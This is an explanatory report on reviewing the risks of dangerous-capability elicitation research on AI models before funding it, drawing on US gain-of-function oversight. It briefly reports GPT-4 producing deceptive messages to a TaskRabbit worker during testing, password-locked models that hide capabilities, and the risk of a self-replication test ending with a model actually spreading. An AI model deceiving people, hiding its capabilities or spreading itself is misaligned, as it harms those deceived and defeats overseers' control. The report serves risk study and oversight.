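# Reviewing the risks of dangerous capability elicitation research before funding it

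## What elicitation research is and why a funder would review it first

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most that an AI model can do, through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. AI safety researchers use it to detect, measure or demonstrate dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone obtain a pathogen or attack a computer network. They want to know about a danger before somebody exploits it, but they may produce the dangerous thing themselves, or something close to it. Before committing money, a funder may therefore want a pre-funding review of the proposal's risks, separate from the review of its scientific merit.

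Biology funders faced this problem earlier. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. In a small, disputed part of it, researchers make pathogens more dangerous in order to learn how they might become so in nature. US agencies have been writing and revising rules for that work since 2012.

### Why weak elicitation gives false reassurance

A language model does not display all its abilities on request. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, so a tester who simply asks may get a refusal and learn nothing about whether the model could do the task. What a tester finds also depends on technique. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that having it reason step by step markedly improved its results.

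Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, cited some measurements of this effect in its 2025 call for proposals on AI evaluation. In one study, fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples) improved GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while changes to the scaffolding (the agent software around the model) made no statistically significant difference. But METR, a nonprofit evaluator, got significantly better results from OpenAI's o1-preview after changing the scaffolding, so a tester cannot know beforehand which technique will improve a model's results.

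So a success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves only that this tester, with this much time and skill, did not elicit it. Developers acknowledge this in their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that aims to approximate everything an adversary could extract. The developer tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In response to some critics' conclusion that such tests reveal little about real risk, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that policymakers can still use the tests if they read results as lower bounds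 and leave a conservative safety margin.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an experiment that created the problem on purpose by training models to perform well only when given a password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, using few or no good answers, to see how much performance came back. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, fine-tuning recovered the hidden capabilities efficiently. That is good news for testers, although a deliberate lock may be easier to undo than a weakness that nobody designed. The result is awkward for a funder because a trustworthy measurement of a dangerous model may require training the model further.

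### Five kinds of project

The mildest kind of project is a question set. Researchers write questions that test knowledge a malicious person would need, or related knowledge, and grade a model's answers. LAB-Bench, for instance, tests whether a model can design scientific protocols and reason about tables and figures. Asking the questions harms nobody, but writing them can be hazardous because an expert answer key to the hardest steps of a harmful project would help someone attempting it.

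Agent tests give the model tools and a goal and let it act inside a simulated environment. In Cybench, the model attempts capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises that use deliberately vulnerable systems. The hardest take people days. Designers can also replace a harmful task with a proxy, a harmless one that needs the same skills. Shevlane and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind game called Make-me-say, which tests manipulation by having the model steer an unwitting conversation partner into saying a chosen word. Because the model acts as well as answers, safety depends on how well the simulation contains those actions.

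Neither method measures uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model's help than without it. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants. Researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without the model, then compare how the two groups do on a harmful or related task. Open Philanthropy's call lists such trials with novices among the work it would support, along with standards for running them. To represent a determined attacker, participants need a model with its safeguards off. Participants also retain what they learn during the trial.

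A team can go further and train a model to reach its worst case by removing its refusals and giving it practice in the dangerous subject. The argument for doing this is strongest when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone could then do the same training. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives planned publication of the weights as its example of when to fine-tune. The training produces a new file containing a more dangerous model.

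Public demonstrations may be the most hazardous. Shevlane and colleagues recommend using videos or interactive exhibits to show policymakers, company leaders and the public what a model can do. These demonstrations work only if people see and talk about them, so they can't be kept out of view the way a worst-case model can be kept on a guarded server.

This ranking is rough, so a reviewer has to look at the particular project. A demonstration of a proxy task may well carry less risk than a question set that brings together, for the first time, ways to get past the difficult parts of making a weapon.

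### Who commissions the work, and what it decides

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the deepest access to their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for that. But Open Philanthropy points out that developers also have an incentive to play down risks, which creates a demand for outside tests that foundations and governments pay for. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants of typically $200,000 to $5 million, over six months to two years, to universities, nonprofits and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also requested evaluations and scaffolding aimed at extreme risks.

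These channels are connected, so a grant to a small research group can end up informing a decision about a product with a very large number of users. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the British and American government institutes tested both models with LAB-Bench, Cybench and tasks from METR. Open Philanthropy cites these as examples of what its earlier call, in 2023, led to.

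Shevlane and colleagues want the results to guide developers on whether to start or continue training a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to report to outsiders and how tightly to secure it. Some developers have made "if-then commitments" to take a stated step, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model crosses a capability threshold. Sixteen companies signed frontier safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. These decisions and commitments all depend on the tests. If elicitation is weak, a model can cross a threshold without anyone noticing, so turning down every hazardous proposal is also risky.

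The criteria funders use to judge merit can also favour more hazardous research. Open Philanthropy prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. It wants benchmarks to include the most difficult tasks that a given threat requires and, in cyberoffence, to cover an attack from beginning to end. These criteria are scientifically sensible. The foundation cites Luca Righetti's argument that existing tests are too easy: a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A harder and more realistic test would resolve that uncertainty, but it would also bring the test materials closer to what a real attack involves. Because a merit panel will tend to reward applicants for proposing such tests, there is good reason to have somebody else review the risk.

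A funder should review the research before awarding the grant, while it can still ask for a proxy task, a weaker model or a smaller audience. Cancelling the grant later does not get rid of a dataset or model that the project has already produced.

### Four routes to harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* also describes, at an early stage in the field, how this work can go wrong. Its contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and institutes, so practitioners were in effect warning about their own methods. A funder can group the hazards into four types: accidents during the work, theft or leaks of what it produces, information hazards, and setting a target that others then pursue.

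Tests can cause accidents because they often expose the model to the outside world. When the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, evaluated GPT-4, it used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself and spread could end with the model actually spreading. They also mention more ordinary harms, such as distress to participating crowdworkers. A reviewer would want to know what the test environment connects to, whom the model might reach, and who can shut the test down.

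The datasets and models that elicitation research produces can be stolen or leaked. Another group could fine-tune its own model on a dataset meant for testing, and a thief could copy the file containing a trained model. Shevlane and colleagues list staff and contractors, outside attackers including states, and the model itself among the threats that security must cover. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for guidance on handling test sets and fine-tuning data that might be dangerous or even classified. A university group or a small nonprofit will seldom have the security of a large developer, and a good score for scientific merit does not make up for that.

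An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. It can arise without theft, because the researchers may publish the information themselves. Results can be hazardous just by showing that something works. Shevlane and colleagues draw a parallel with the nuclear bomb, since by one account the most valuable secret about it in the 1940s was that it could be built. Techniques are a separate worry, because a way of eliciting a capability from one model may work on similar models. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution where finding the technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation, presumably because less able attackers lack these. In biosecurity, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explicitly includes information hazards in its definition of "significant negative societal consequences".

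The last route, which is easier to overlook, is that people may use a benchmark as a target for improving models, which is much of a benchmark's purpose in ordinary AI research. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues gave a related warning that published results could spur investment in weapons programmes, and that developers who learned they were behind might cut corners on safety to catch up. In a 2025 funding call, Open Philanthropy asked directly for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". The same call favours finely graded scores and tasks that allow feedback and repeated attempts. Those features improve measurement, but they would also make a benchmark easier to train against.

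This probably matters more for some subjects than others. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make models better at AI research, so one more benchmark there may change little. For an ability with no legitimate market, a well-made public benchmark could do more to attract effort.

### The ferret studies and the rules that followed

Some of this research involves deliberately training dangerous models, which Shevlane and colleagues compare with gain-of-function research in virology. They apply the comparison to work in which producing the dangerous capability would itself be a research contribution good enough for an academic conference, and especially to work that yields a highly capable, general-purpose model. They suggest that such research may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. They exclude fine-tuning an existing model with off-the-shelf methods from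 the comparison.

The virology dispute began with two studies of H5N1 avian influenza, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 killed an estimated 60 per cent of the people who caught it but did not spread easily between people. The two groups tested whether it could acquire that ability, using ferrets because they catch and spread influenza much as people do. In *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission*, Imai and colleagues (2012) adapted a hybrid of H5N1 and a human pandemic strain until it spread between ferrets in respiratory droplets. Herfst and colleagues altered H5N1 itself until it passed between ferrets through the air. None of the ferrets that caught this virus through the air died, and an existing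 antiviral drug still worked against it. According to NEJM Clinician (2012), the papers were published one after the other that year, following an intense public debate over whether to publish them at all.

In these studies, researchers clearly answered an important public health question by making the kind of virus everyone feared. Supporters of such experiments say they help with surveillance and vaccines. Critics say safer methods could help as much. The dispute remains unresolved. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that the work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

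US policy has changed several times since. In 2012 the government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), which is life science research whose results could be misapplied to cause serious harm. In October 2014, after the ferret studies and unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House science office paused funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It issued guidance for a new review process in January 2017, and that December the health department adopted the P3CO framework for reviewing proposals that involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens made likely to spread widely and cause severe disease by increasing their transmissibility or virulence. A May 2024 policy merged the DURC and P3CO rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional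 Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an order giving the science office 120 days to revise or replace it. In June NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and was released publicly on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body.

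Most elicitation research falls outside this system. The U.S. Government policy does not prohibit in silico research (done entirely on computers), even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules do apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that came out of computer work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to have an interagency group monitor developments in AI itself. A foundation considering an elicitation proposal therefore cannot assume that federal biosecurity reviewers have examined it, and will usually have to arrange a review itself.

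It can start from existing practice, both in the agencies and private funders that have handled gain-of-function proposals and in the AI funders and laboratories that approve elicitation work today. After that, the review has to answer these questions about the proposal:

1. Does it need a risk review at all?
2. Who should carry out the review, and to whom do they answer?
3. Do the expected benefits justify the risk, and could a safer design deliver most of them?
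4. What conditions should the funder attach to the way the team does the work?
5. What may the team publish or share, and with whom, given that the funder should settle this before the results exist?
6. Which of the criteria borrowed from biosecurity make sense for an AI model, and which depended on the hazard being a living organism in a laboratory?

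## How US agencies and private funders review gain-of-function proposals

The P3CO framework is no longer in force, but it is the easiest of these reviews to study because HHS, the US health department, published both its criteria and the outcome of every case. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied when a funding agency could reasonably expect a project to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Viruses found in nature fell outside the framework, however dangerous, because they were not enhanced. So did strains that scientists modified during disease surveillance or vaccine development, such as strains bred to grow quickly for manufacture.

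### From merit review to a funding decision

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the reviewers favored it and the agency was considering funding it, the agency had to decide whether the work was likely to involve an enhanced pathogen. If so, the agency had to refer the proposal to the department with the information needed for its review. In practice the agency was NIH, which sent a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan with each project.

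HHS then convened a multidisciplinary review group. The framework lists expertise in scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics, biodefense, public health policy, and public health preparedness and response. It also lists the development and availability of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and the federal rules on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under government regulation. The group also included the funding agency's perspective, and the chair could add non-voting members from other departments.

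The group could recommend any of the following:

- fund the research as it stands;
- do not fund it;
- fund it if the researchers change certain experiments;
- fund it if the government or the institution adopts certain safety measures;
- some other course that the group thinks appropriate.

The funding agency made the final decision. It had to consider the recommendation, write any safety measures into the terms of the award, report its decision to HHS and the White House science office, and make sure the researchers followed the terms. The safety measures could include redesigning an experiment, tightening containment, or checking that existing drugs would work against whatever the project produced.

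Reviewing scientific merit before risk saves effort, because risk reviewers never see proposals that fail merit review. But by the time they see a proposal, a panel of scientists has endorsed it and an agency has become interested, which may make it harder to reject.

### The eight criteria

HHS gave the group eight criteria. In plain words:

1. Independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound.
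2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible method would answer the same question equally well at less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can and will work safely and securely, and that they can respond quickly to accidents, lapses in procedure and security breaches.
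6. The team can be expected to communicate its results responsibly, within the law and the terms of the grant, so that society gets the benefit.
7. The type of funding lets the government manage the risks and oversee the work until it ends.
8. The research is ethically justifiable. Reviewers should consider the avoidance of harm, the doing of good, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship.

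The second criterion counts a pathogen's danger in the proposal's favour, presumably because an experiment on a threat nobody expects to meet in nature would create a new risk without helping anyone understand an existing one.

Under HHS's rule, the group would recommend against funding a proposal that failed any of the eight criteria, so even a brilliant experiment should have been turned down if the laboratory was badly run. Whether an institution has a tested accident plan is largely a factual question, but the third and eighth criteria require judgement. HHS set no scale or threshold for either, so two careful groups could disagree about the same proposal. The group could also ask for changes, so a proposal that failed at first could still pass later.

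HHS also named seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra care, including ones that would make a pathogen more transmissible, help it resist treatment, or bring back an extinct one. In 2017, the list was meant to prompt reviewers to read such proposals more closely. The 2026 policy uses the same categories, but with a very different effect.

### The whole record: four projects

*Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the preparedness arm of HHS, lists all four projects the group reviewed. Each had already passed NIH's scientific review.

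| Project | Year of referral | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019; its support has since ended |
| Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019; its support ended in August 2020 |
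| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the other parts until March 2021 |
| Not public | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of it |

The two approvals went to projects that were already under way. NIH's reviewers had found both meritorious in 2013, and NIH had funded them through a type of award that let it add special conditions later. When the White House paused this kind of work in October 2014, NIH redirected the money within the same awards to other research. The seventh criterion is useful in such cases because, with a less flexible award, NIH might have had to choose between cancelling a project and letting it run. In 2018 the group asked for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIH made them conditions of the awards. NIH released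 the money about six years after the original scientific review.

After 2018 the group approved no enhanced-pathogen work. In the 2019 case NIH removed the dangerous experiments and funded the rest. This is a useful precedent for any funder, because a large proposal often contains one or two hazardous parts that the applicants can do without. The 2024 case shows that removing the hazardous parts doesn't always save a project. NIH dropped all of it, and the public record does not explain why.

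Four cases are too few to show whether the criteria separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. There may have been only four because scientists seldom propose such work. But the group saw only the proposals that the funding agency referred, so the number may also be low because NIH read "reasonably anticipated" narrowly.

According to ASPR, information about the refused proposals is not public because NIH did not fund the work. The reasons for a refusal are probably the most instructive thing a review produces. Another funder who receives the 2024 proposal next year could not learn from ASPR's page that HHS had already objected to it.

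### The policies built on lists

P3CO covered a very small number of extreme cases. The policies on dual use research of concern (DURC) were meant to catch a wider class of experiments, and they relied on lists of agents and effects. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they were funding, and a 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to review their own. Under both, reviewers first checked whether a project used one of 15 named agents and toxins, and whether it could be expected to produce one of seven named effects, such as making the agent more harmful or harder to treat. If it met both conditions, they then decided whether it met the definition of DURC.

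A grants officer with no training in virology can apply most of a list, but the list does not catch a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH science policy official, told a Senate committee that the government had developed each of its policies in reaction to the obvious threat of the time, and that this showed in how they were constructed. She added that none of them was put together in haste, and that the system was arguably the most rigorous in the world.

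The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules with P3CO and sorted research into two categories.

Category 1 kept the structure of the DURC policies but lengthened the lists of agents and effects. The agents now included all the select agents, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most of those in the next group down. The list of effects grew to nine. As before, a project counted only if it also met the definition.

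Category 2 replaced P3CO. It covered pathogens that had pandemic potential or were likely to gain it through the planned modifications. The experiment also had to be likely to make the pathogen spread better among people, make it more virulent in people, help it evade human immunity, or involve an extinct or previously enhanced pandemic pathogen, and reviewers had to judge that the result might seriously threaten public health, the health system's ability to function, or national security. Research that fitted both categories counted as Category 2. The ferret studies would probably have been Category 2, since highly pathogenic avian influenza is a select agent and the studies were designed to test whether it could spread between mammals.

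A funder outside government could copy how the procedure divided the work. The scientist made the first assessment and flagged the proposal when submitting it. If the agency thought the science was good, it told the scientist's institution, whose review committee checked the assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a mitigation plan. For Category 1, the funding agency then decided whether the benefits justified the risks. Category 2 proposals also went to a multidisciplinary department-level group before the agency decided. In both categories, the sensitive experiments had to wait until the agency approved the plan. If a project came to fall into either category after it had started, the scientist had to stop and report it.

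Most proposals would therefore never have reached the senior reviewers, and more dangerous proposals would have received more scrutiny. It is unknown whether the policy would have worked. NIH (2025) issued instructions for applying it that January and rescinded them on 7 May, a day after the policy was due to take effect.

### The 2026 ban and the research just outside it

The July 2026 policy begins from a different premise. Under P3CO, reviewers could conclude that a dangerous experiment was worth doing. The U.S. Government now holds that some research should not take place "in any circumstance". To fall under the ban on federal funding, a project has to involve a biological agent, be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society, and be aimed at, or at substantial risk of, at least one of seven outcomes:

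1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
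6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

In 2017, HHS asked its reviewers to take extra care with almost exactly the same list of experiments, which can now disqualify a proposal. The range of organisms has also widened. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. Work like the two influenza projects that HHS accepted in 2018 would probably be ineligible today, since their titles suggest that they studied how avian viruses become transmissible.

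The policy also defines a category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes as the banned research. Federal agencies may fund it only after the independent review body has assessed it and made a recommendation. The two categories differ in whether the research carries a "substantial risk" of such an outcome or only the possibility of one, and the policy gives no numerical threshold for either.

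The purpose of the review has also changed. The new body must ensure that a borderline project does not meet the definition of banned research. Its members will weigh benefits to some extent, because they receive a risk-benefit assessment and, under a footnote to the definition, a contribution to medical countermeasures should count against the possible harm. But if they conclude that a project does meet the definition, they cannot approve it, however large the benefits. The mitigation plan must likewise set out changes to the experiments that ensure no banned research happens. The policy's definitions add that it is not a plan for allowing banned or even potential research to go ahead. The inclusion of potential research is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which allows such research after review.

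A funder of elicitation research could not use this test unchanged. Elicitation projects set out to find dangerous capabilities, so a rule against anything that "seeks" a dangerous outcome would exclude nearly all of them before anyone considered their value.

### Signatures, assessments and penalties

Before applying, each lead scientist must decide whether the project meets either definition and confirm the decision in writing. The institution attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the scientist's statement is correct, and a designated official certifies the application. The agency rechecks the statements for proposals it may fund and looks for risky work that the applicants did not identify.

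If the scientist thinks a project may qualify, an institutional committee must help with an initial risk-benefit analysis before the proposal is submitted. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency becomes interested in funding the work, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a mitigation plan, which the agency forwards to the review body. As under the 2024 policy, they write the full assessment only once a proposal has a real chance of being funded. Because the initial analysis comes before submission, some scientists and committees will do it for proposals that are then rejected on merit.

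The review body should reply within 90 days where practicable. For a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security, an agency head can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days. The required expertise resembles the P3CO list, with clinical medicine, cybersecurity and law enforcement added. The body must name its members and report each year on its recommendations. If these reports are at all detailed, outsiders will learn more from them than they did from P3CO. The policy has no equivalent of P3CO's eight criteria and leaves the body to write its own.

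Most proposals will come with a negative statement, in which the scientist declares that the work falls outside both definitions. The body may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of these statements each year. Because so many life scientists apply for federal money, a 25 per cent sample could include thousands of files. But since that figure is a maximum, a body with a small staff could check a handful and still comply.

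The penalties are heavier than anything in the P3CO framework. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly can bring the same penalties. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own. Award terms must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

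These rules encourage cautious scientists to avoid borderline projects, because declaring one means more paperwork and a long wait, and failing to declare one could end a career. Regulators would sometimes want this, but it also discourages work that only superficially resembles the dangerous kind.

### Whether the new system is working yet

The deadlines for the new system have started to pass. Counting from 20 July, agencies had 90 days (until 18 October 2026) to set up the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance to research institutions. The policy is slightly inconsistent about the second deadline, because an earlier passage gives agencies 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to issue implementation guidance.

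There is no sign that the review body is active. ASPR's page has a heading for 2026 reviews but lists none. ASPR says the body will operate through a federally funded research and development center, an outside organisation that does research for the government, and that details will follow. The page does not name the center or any members.

NIH's guidance doesn't seem to have appeared either. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes, which compliance staff use to track new requirements, still had the policy on its watchlist in mid-November and advised institutions to keep monitoring for agency guidance. Its most recent entry concerns a notice of 16 November, one day before the deadline, so it might not show guidance published at the last minute. It did include the guidance NIH released on 13 November for a separate policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, so the list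 was probably still being kept up to date.

The delay holds up the projects that NIH suspended in June 2025, when it also ended support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will lift once agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Until then, nobody can clear a suspended project, even one that would prove harmless. Even then, borderline proposals may have to wait, because institutions can't send them forward without committees and written procedures, which they have until mid-January to set up. An institution that took all of that time and then waited the full 90 days for an answer would hear in mid-April 2027.

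According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, about 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, and roughly half of them concern tuberculosis. That share is striking because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy specifically left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. An outcome-based test has no such exemption, and a scientist studying drug resistance, for example, may easily come close to the third outcome.

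The U.S. Government says that the policy turns several complex and subjective rules into "a single, clear standard". Two biosecurity specialists interviewed for the Chinese article disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, thinks that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes that it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The text of the policy cannot show whether she is right about the motive, but the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that the chilling effect is real.

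For now, a funder looking for a federal model has a detailed procedure for filing and certifying proposals, but the body that will judge them has published no criteria, and there are no decisions to learn from. The eight P3CO criteria are still a more useful model, even though the government has withdrawn them.

### What private funders have promised

The 2026 policy applies to some privately funded work. Any institution that receives federal life science money must check all its life science research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it, and must report borderline or banned projects to its main federal funder every year. The ban itself applies only to federally funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere. A foundation that supports a company or institute with no federal funding therefore has to rely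 largely on its own review.

Some funders have responded with a voluntary agreement, the International Bio Funders Compact. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, has published the text, which starts from the observation that funders have leverage over how scientists work. Signatories commit to review biosafety and biosecurity before funding a project, check afterwards that grantees follow good practice, write a plan for both that suits their organisation, put a named person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders.

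According to the examples attached to the commitments, qualified staff should review proposals that involve, or could generate, highly transmissible and virulent agents. They should assess the risks, the proposed precautions, the researchers' training, and the adequacy of the laboratory. They should also compare the project with a safer way to meet the same need and with declining the proposal. Declining is easy to forget, because panels that have spent months on an application tend to discuss how to fund it. Requiring them to write down what would happen if nobody funded the project is a sensible way to correct for this.

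The Compact also suggests that signatories could share records of research they have chosen not to fund. This would address a gap in the federal record, which leaves out refused proposals even though applicants can take them elsewhere. The shared file would need careful handling because it would collect dangerous ideas in one place, and applicants might object to it as a kind of blacklist. But even a short note that a proposal had raised concerns would help the next funder.

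The signatories' grant agreements can require researchers to report accidents and near misses, tell the funder about changes that bring new risks, and allow a review of what they publish. They can also let the funder suspend or end the grant after a major violation. But the Compact sets no penalty for signatories that neglect their commitments and doesn't require them to publish their decisions.

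### Three steps for a funder without a large staff

Foundations that sign the Compact still need to know what to ask, and NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* sets out a three-step procedure. An interdisciplinary group that included Lipsitch contributed to the guidance, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded it. Not every signatory necessarily endorses it.

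As under the federal rules, the risk review comes after the scientific one, and only for shortlisted proposals. It begins with a rapid screen. The guidance for work done entirely on computers is still being developed, so funders have to rely on other guidelines for now. For all other work, funders check whether the project involves a pathogen already known to cause epidemics or pandemics, would modify an agent in a way that increases its capacity for large-scale harm, or involves an agent whose capacity for such harm is unknown. A proposal that meets any of these criteria gets a detailed assessment, and the rest return to ordinary safety checks.

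The third question fills a gap in the older federal rules, because NTI treats limited knowledge of a virus as a reason for closer scrutiny. A newly collected, little-studied virus would not have been on the DURC list, and P3CO exempted naturally occurring viruses.

In the second step, the research should go ahead only if the funder and the applicant can meet four core requirements:

- they demonstrate that the work will be safe, secure and responsible;
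- they show that they have taken measures to minimise the remaining risk;
- they give adequate assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for distributing them fairly around the world;
- they demonstrate that no safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

The third and fourth requirements are much stricter than their P3CO counterparts. HHS asked whether potential benefits to society justified the risks, and set no date for the benefits. NTI wants them soon, which would rule out much basic research on dangerous pathogens, including work whose value might become clear only decades later. A funder may find that too restrictive. The argument for the requirement is that distant benefits are easy to promise and almost impossible to check, while the experiment is risky from the start.

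The fourth requirement changes what a project is compared with. Under P3CO, a project passed if no safer method would answer the same question. That favours the applicant, who chooses the question. For example, trying it may be the best way to find out whether a particular bird virus can evolve to spread through the air between mammals. In 2018 the review group concluded that neither influenza project had a feasible, equally effective and less risky alternative. Under the NTI guidance, reviewers should consider whether the same money could produce comparable public health benefits in another way, such as vaccine development, even if the scientific knowledge gained were different. Reviewers could therefore find an alternative to an experiment even when no other method would answer its question.

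The guidance divides risk assessment into questions about the size of a possible harm and questions about its probability. Questions about size include population immunity, the traits that the research might add, and whether a malicious person could repurpose the methods. Questions about probability include whether the procedures will create infectious aerosols and whether the team will handle large volumes, use infected animals or try untested techniques. They also cover the safety staff's experience and the institution's record. A yes to a question about size or hazardous procedures generally indicates more risk, but the guidance has no formula for combining the answers. Under the guidance, the funder makes the final judgement and should consider whether the people exposed to the danger are the ones who would benefit.

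The last step is to check precautions. The funder confirms that the laboratory meets recognised standards, that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the proposal, and that the project has money and staff for safety. It asks for a security plan, covering matters such as staff screening and tracking materials, and a plan to review sensitive findings before publication. The researchers also need a procedure for pausing work and telling the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. If something is missing, the funder can often pay to add it. If a critical risk remains that nobody can reduce, the work should not proceed.

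A small foundation could follow most of this with a few outside advisers. Making the final judgement independent is harder, because under the Compact the organisation that wants to fund the project also reviews it. P3CO at least moved the review from the funding agency to its parent department. The 2026 policy moves it further away, to a separate body, but there is no sign yet that this body is operating.

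## How AI funders and laboratories approve elicitation work today

AI funders have published a lot about merit, eligibility and money, but little about hazards. One fund's criteria include a paragraph on hazards, and a large British programme's include half a sentence. Open Philanthropy treated the safe handling of dangerous test material as a problem for researchers to solve. These documents show only what funders told applicants. A grant officer worried about a proposal can consult an adviser privately, so funders may have checked for risks without publishing anything about it.

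### Open Philanthropy's call for harder tests

Applicants to the 2025 call began with an expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy suggested should take no more than an hour. If staff liked the idea, they usually asked for a full proposal, which would take another two to six hours, and then decided whether to open a grant investigation. Open Philanthropy hoped to respond to both the expression of interest and the proposal within about three weeks each. During the investigation, the applicant could still change the project in discussion with a staff member, and would work out a final budget. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted money to found an organisation, although companies faced a higher bar.

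A proposed benchmark had to be relevant to a global catastrophe, test AI agents, measure what it claimed to measure, be hard enough that models would not soon reach the top score, and follow good scientific practice. These five criteria are all about the quality of the measurement. A P3CO panel could have used them to judge whether the research was sound, but not whether the team could keep the results safe.

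The scientific criteria affect the hazards anyway. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to keep a representative set of test questions private, because published questions can leak into training data and inflate scores. This also keeps some sensitive material out of circulation, but it gives little protection when the whole subject is hazardous, because the published questions resemble the private ones. Researchers also had to document their scaffolding, prompts and other enhancements clearly, which helps other scientists repeat a test but may spread hazardous techniques.

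An application can itself contain sensitive information. For any capability outside its own list, Open Philanthropy required applicants to provide a specific threat model showing why the capability was necessary for a catastrophe. In biology, a good threat model might identify the steps that attackers find hardest. A funder that asks for a threat model should tell applicants how much detail to put in an online form and who will read it.

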